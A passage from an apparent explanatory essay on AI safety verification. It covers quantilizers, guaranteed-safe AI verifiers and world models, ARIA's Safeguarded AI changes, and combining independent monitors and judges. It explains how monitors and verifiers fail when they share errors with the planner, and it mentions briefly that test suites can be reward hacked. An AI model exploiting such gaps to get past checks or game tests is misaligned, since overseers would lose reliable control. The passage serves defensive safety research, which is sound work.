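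This approach gives a lower score. If the scores of trusted plans follow a normal distribution, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Reducing q to 0.01% raises that average to about 4.0 but raises the bound on harm from 0.01 to 1, so the extra optimization increases the possible harm much more than the score. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because drawing n plans makes any given plan at most n times as likely to be chosen.

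The design's main weakness is that its guarantee depends on having a trusted distribution. If the distribution comes from an imitator that gives a disastrous plan too high a probability, the quantilizer can multiply that error by 1/q. Even with a good source of plans, it takes about 30,000 plans without an incident to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 causes serious harm. If the task is new, the trusted plans may not include one that does it well. *MONA* also notes that it is hard to judge what counts as "good enough".

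A quantilizer should also choose whole plans instead of single steps. If it quantilizes each step of a three-step plan with q at 1%, a plan can become up to a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution, which makes the bound useless.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want a separate verifier to approve everything that a powerful AI system does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs with three parts:

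- A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's output.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the output satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can be as complicated as its developers like, because the verifier doesn't have to analyze it. The AI can supply a proof along with its plan, and a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. Like a reference monitor, that program is small enough to verify.

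Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part. The options for the world model range from having none to having one that follows provably from the laws of physics, and the options for the verifier range from no guarantee to a short proof that people can read. They warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. They want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing.

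The guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an n-step plan that passes the check is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving plans for short periods.

The value of ε has to hold for the steps the planner chooses, and random testing may not show whether it does. Aguilar Martín (2026) demonstrated this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using game world models that a language model wrote as code. The usual test compares the code with the real rules on randomly played games. One model passed with no errors but lacked a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games and about half of skilled ones. A planner using a model with this omission won 40.4% of its games against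 an opponent with the full rules, while a planner that also had the full rules won 49.5%.

In a second game, designed as a worst case, a faulty model passed 8,156 tests, but the planner using it lost every game. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner, the test found four errors and rejected the model. A safety verifier that used the faulty model would be wrong in the same situations as the planner.

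### What ARIA has reported

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. It originally aimed to show that AI could deliver economic benefits under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

In November 2025, ARIA canceled a planned phase of machine-learning research and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. Dalrymple, who then directed the program, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary AI progress to soon supply many of the capabilities that research was meant to produce. In May 2026, his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in a new plan (in *Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less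 likely. According to its *Safeguarded AI* program page, ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

ARIA gave the pace of AI progress as its reason for these decisions, not a failed test of the design. But the decisions leave the case for gatekeepers in physical systems mostly untested. Early projects on physical systems are continuing, and one team has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains.

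The evidence is better for software, where there is less for a world model to leave out. In an earlier US program, HACMS, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than a test suite, because a proof has to cover every case. A proof checker would reject a tax program that only stores ten expected answers, but it would still accept a program that correctly follows a wrong tax rule in the specification.

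### The shared world model

Critics object that the verifier still has the problem it was meant to solve. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the designers still have to convince people that the world model matches reality, so they have only moved the problem "around a bit". In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that strong guarantees against major AI threats will come soon.

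The objection is strongest when the planner and the verifier use the same world model. If the model leaves out black ice, the planner won't slow down for it, and the verifier will still prove that the plan is safe. Some proposals use a shared model deliberately. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) recommends that agents learn one model for both planning and verification, partly because this would make deviations from the specification easier to detect and correct. That benefit is real, but an omission in the model would affect both the plan and the proof.

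Checking plans with separate software doesn't remove the problem either. The robot planner in *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a standard external program to check draft plans while a language model is still writing them. The program tests whether each action is possible and allowed in a symbolic description of the task, but it can't detect anything missing from that description or a failure of perception.

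Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be incomplete and still support a guarantee. The model has to be *sound*, meaning that its predictions are true, but it doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature stays below 50. A sound model of road grip would allow for every level of grip the car might meet, including grip on ice.

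She also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, and a backup controller that takes over when they differ. She argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify, but considers it well suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

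Hatfield-Dodds replied that useful sound models are not feasible, and that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee". Using both a proof and a monitor is consistent, because the proof holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. The point about monitoring is still a fair criticism of anyone who calls the guarantee unconditional. A monitor's main limitation is timing. It can detect ice only after the car starts to slide, and the backup controller can then stop the car only if it was already going slowly enough. A planner that drives as fast as a faulty model allows leaves the controller no margin to do this.

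### Building in one check and keeping another

This suggests combining two checks. The planner uses a conservative check during its search to keep a safe fallback available. A separate check, with a different model and different data, then tests the finished plan.

The built-in check should usually be the stricter of the two. In the speed example, suppose the planner stays 1.5 units below check A's limit, while the outside check B requires a margin of only 0.5 units. If the checks' errors are independent, B rejects about 8% of plans, compared with half if it required the same margin as A. It also stops about nine in ten unsafe plans, reducing the share of executed plans that are unsafe from 0.13% to 0.016%. A rejection means the two limits differ by more than 1.0 unit, which gives engineers a good reason to investigate.

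Almost all of this benefit depends on B making different errors from A. With a correlation of 0.8, B would stop only about one in 100 of the unsafe plans. Shared causes of failure are therefore the first thing to remove. If A predicts traffic with a neural network trained on camera images, B could use radar and simple physics to test whether the car can stop within the clear distance ahead.

Language-model agents need the same separation. The pilot study *VReAct* (2026) used copies of the working model as judges and gave them the same tool outputs, so the judges were least reliable where the working model was also least reliable. *VReAct* proposes testing a stronger model as the judge. The added cost would be modest because a judge needs one or two calls per subtask, while the working model needs seven to 13. A stronger judge that reads the same faulty data could still miss the same danger.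 *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends combining formal rules with learned judgment and recording the source of each piece of information about a robot's surroundings.
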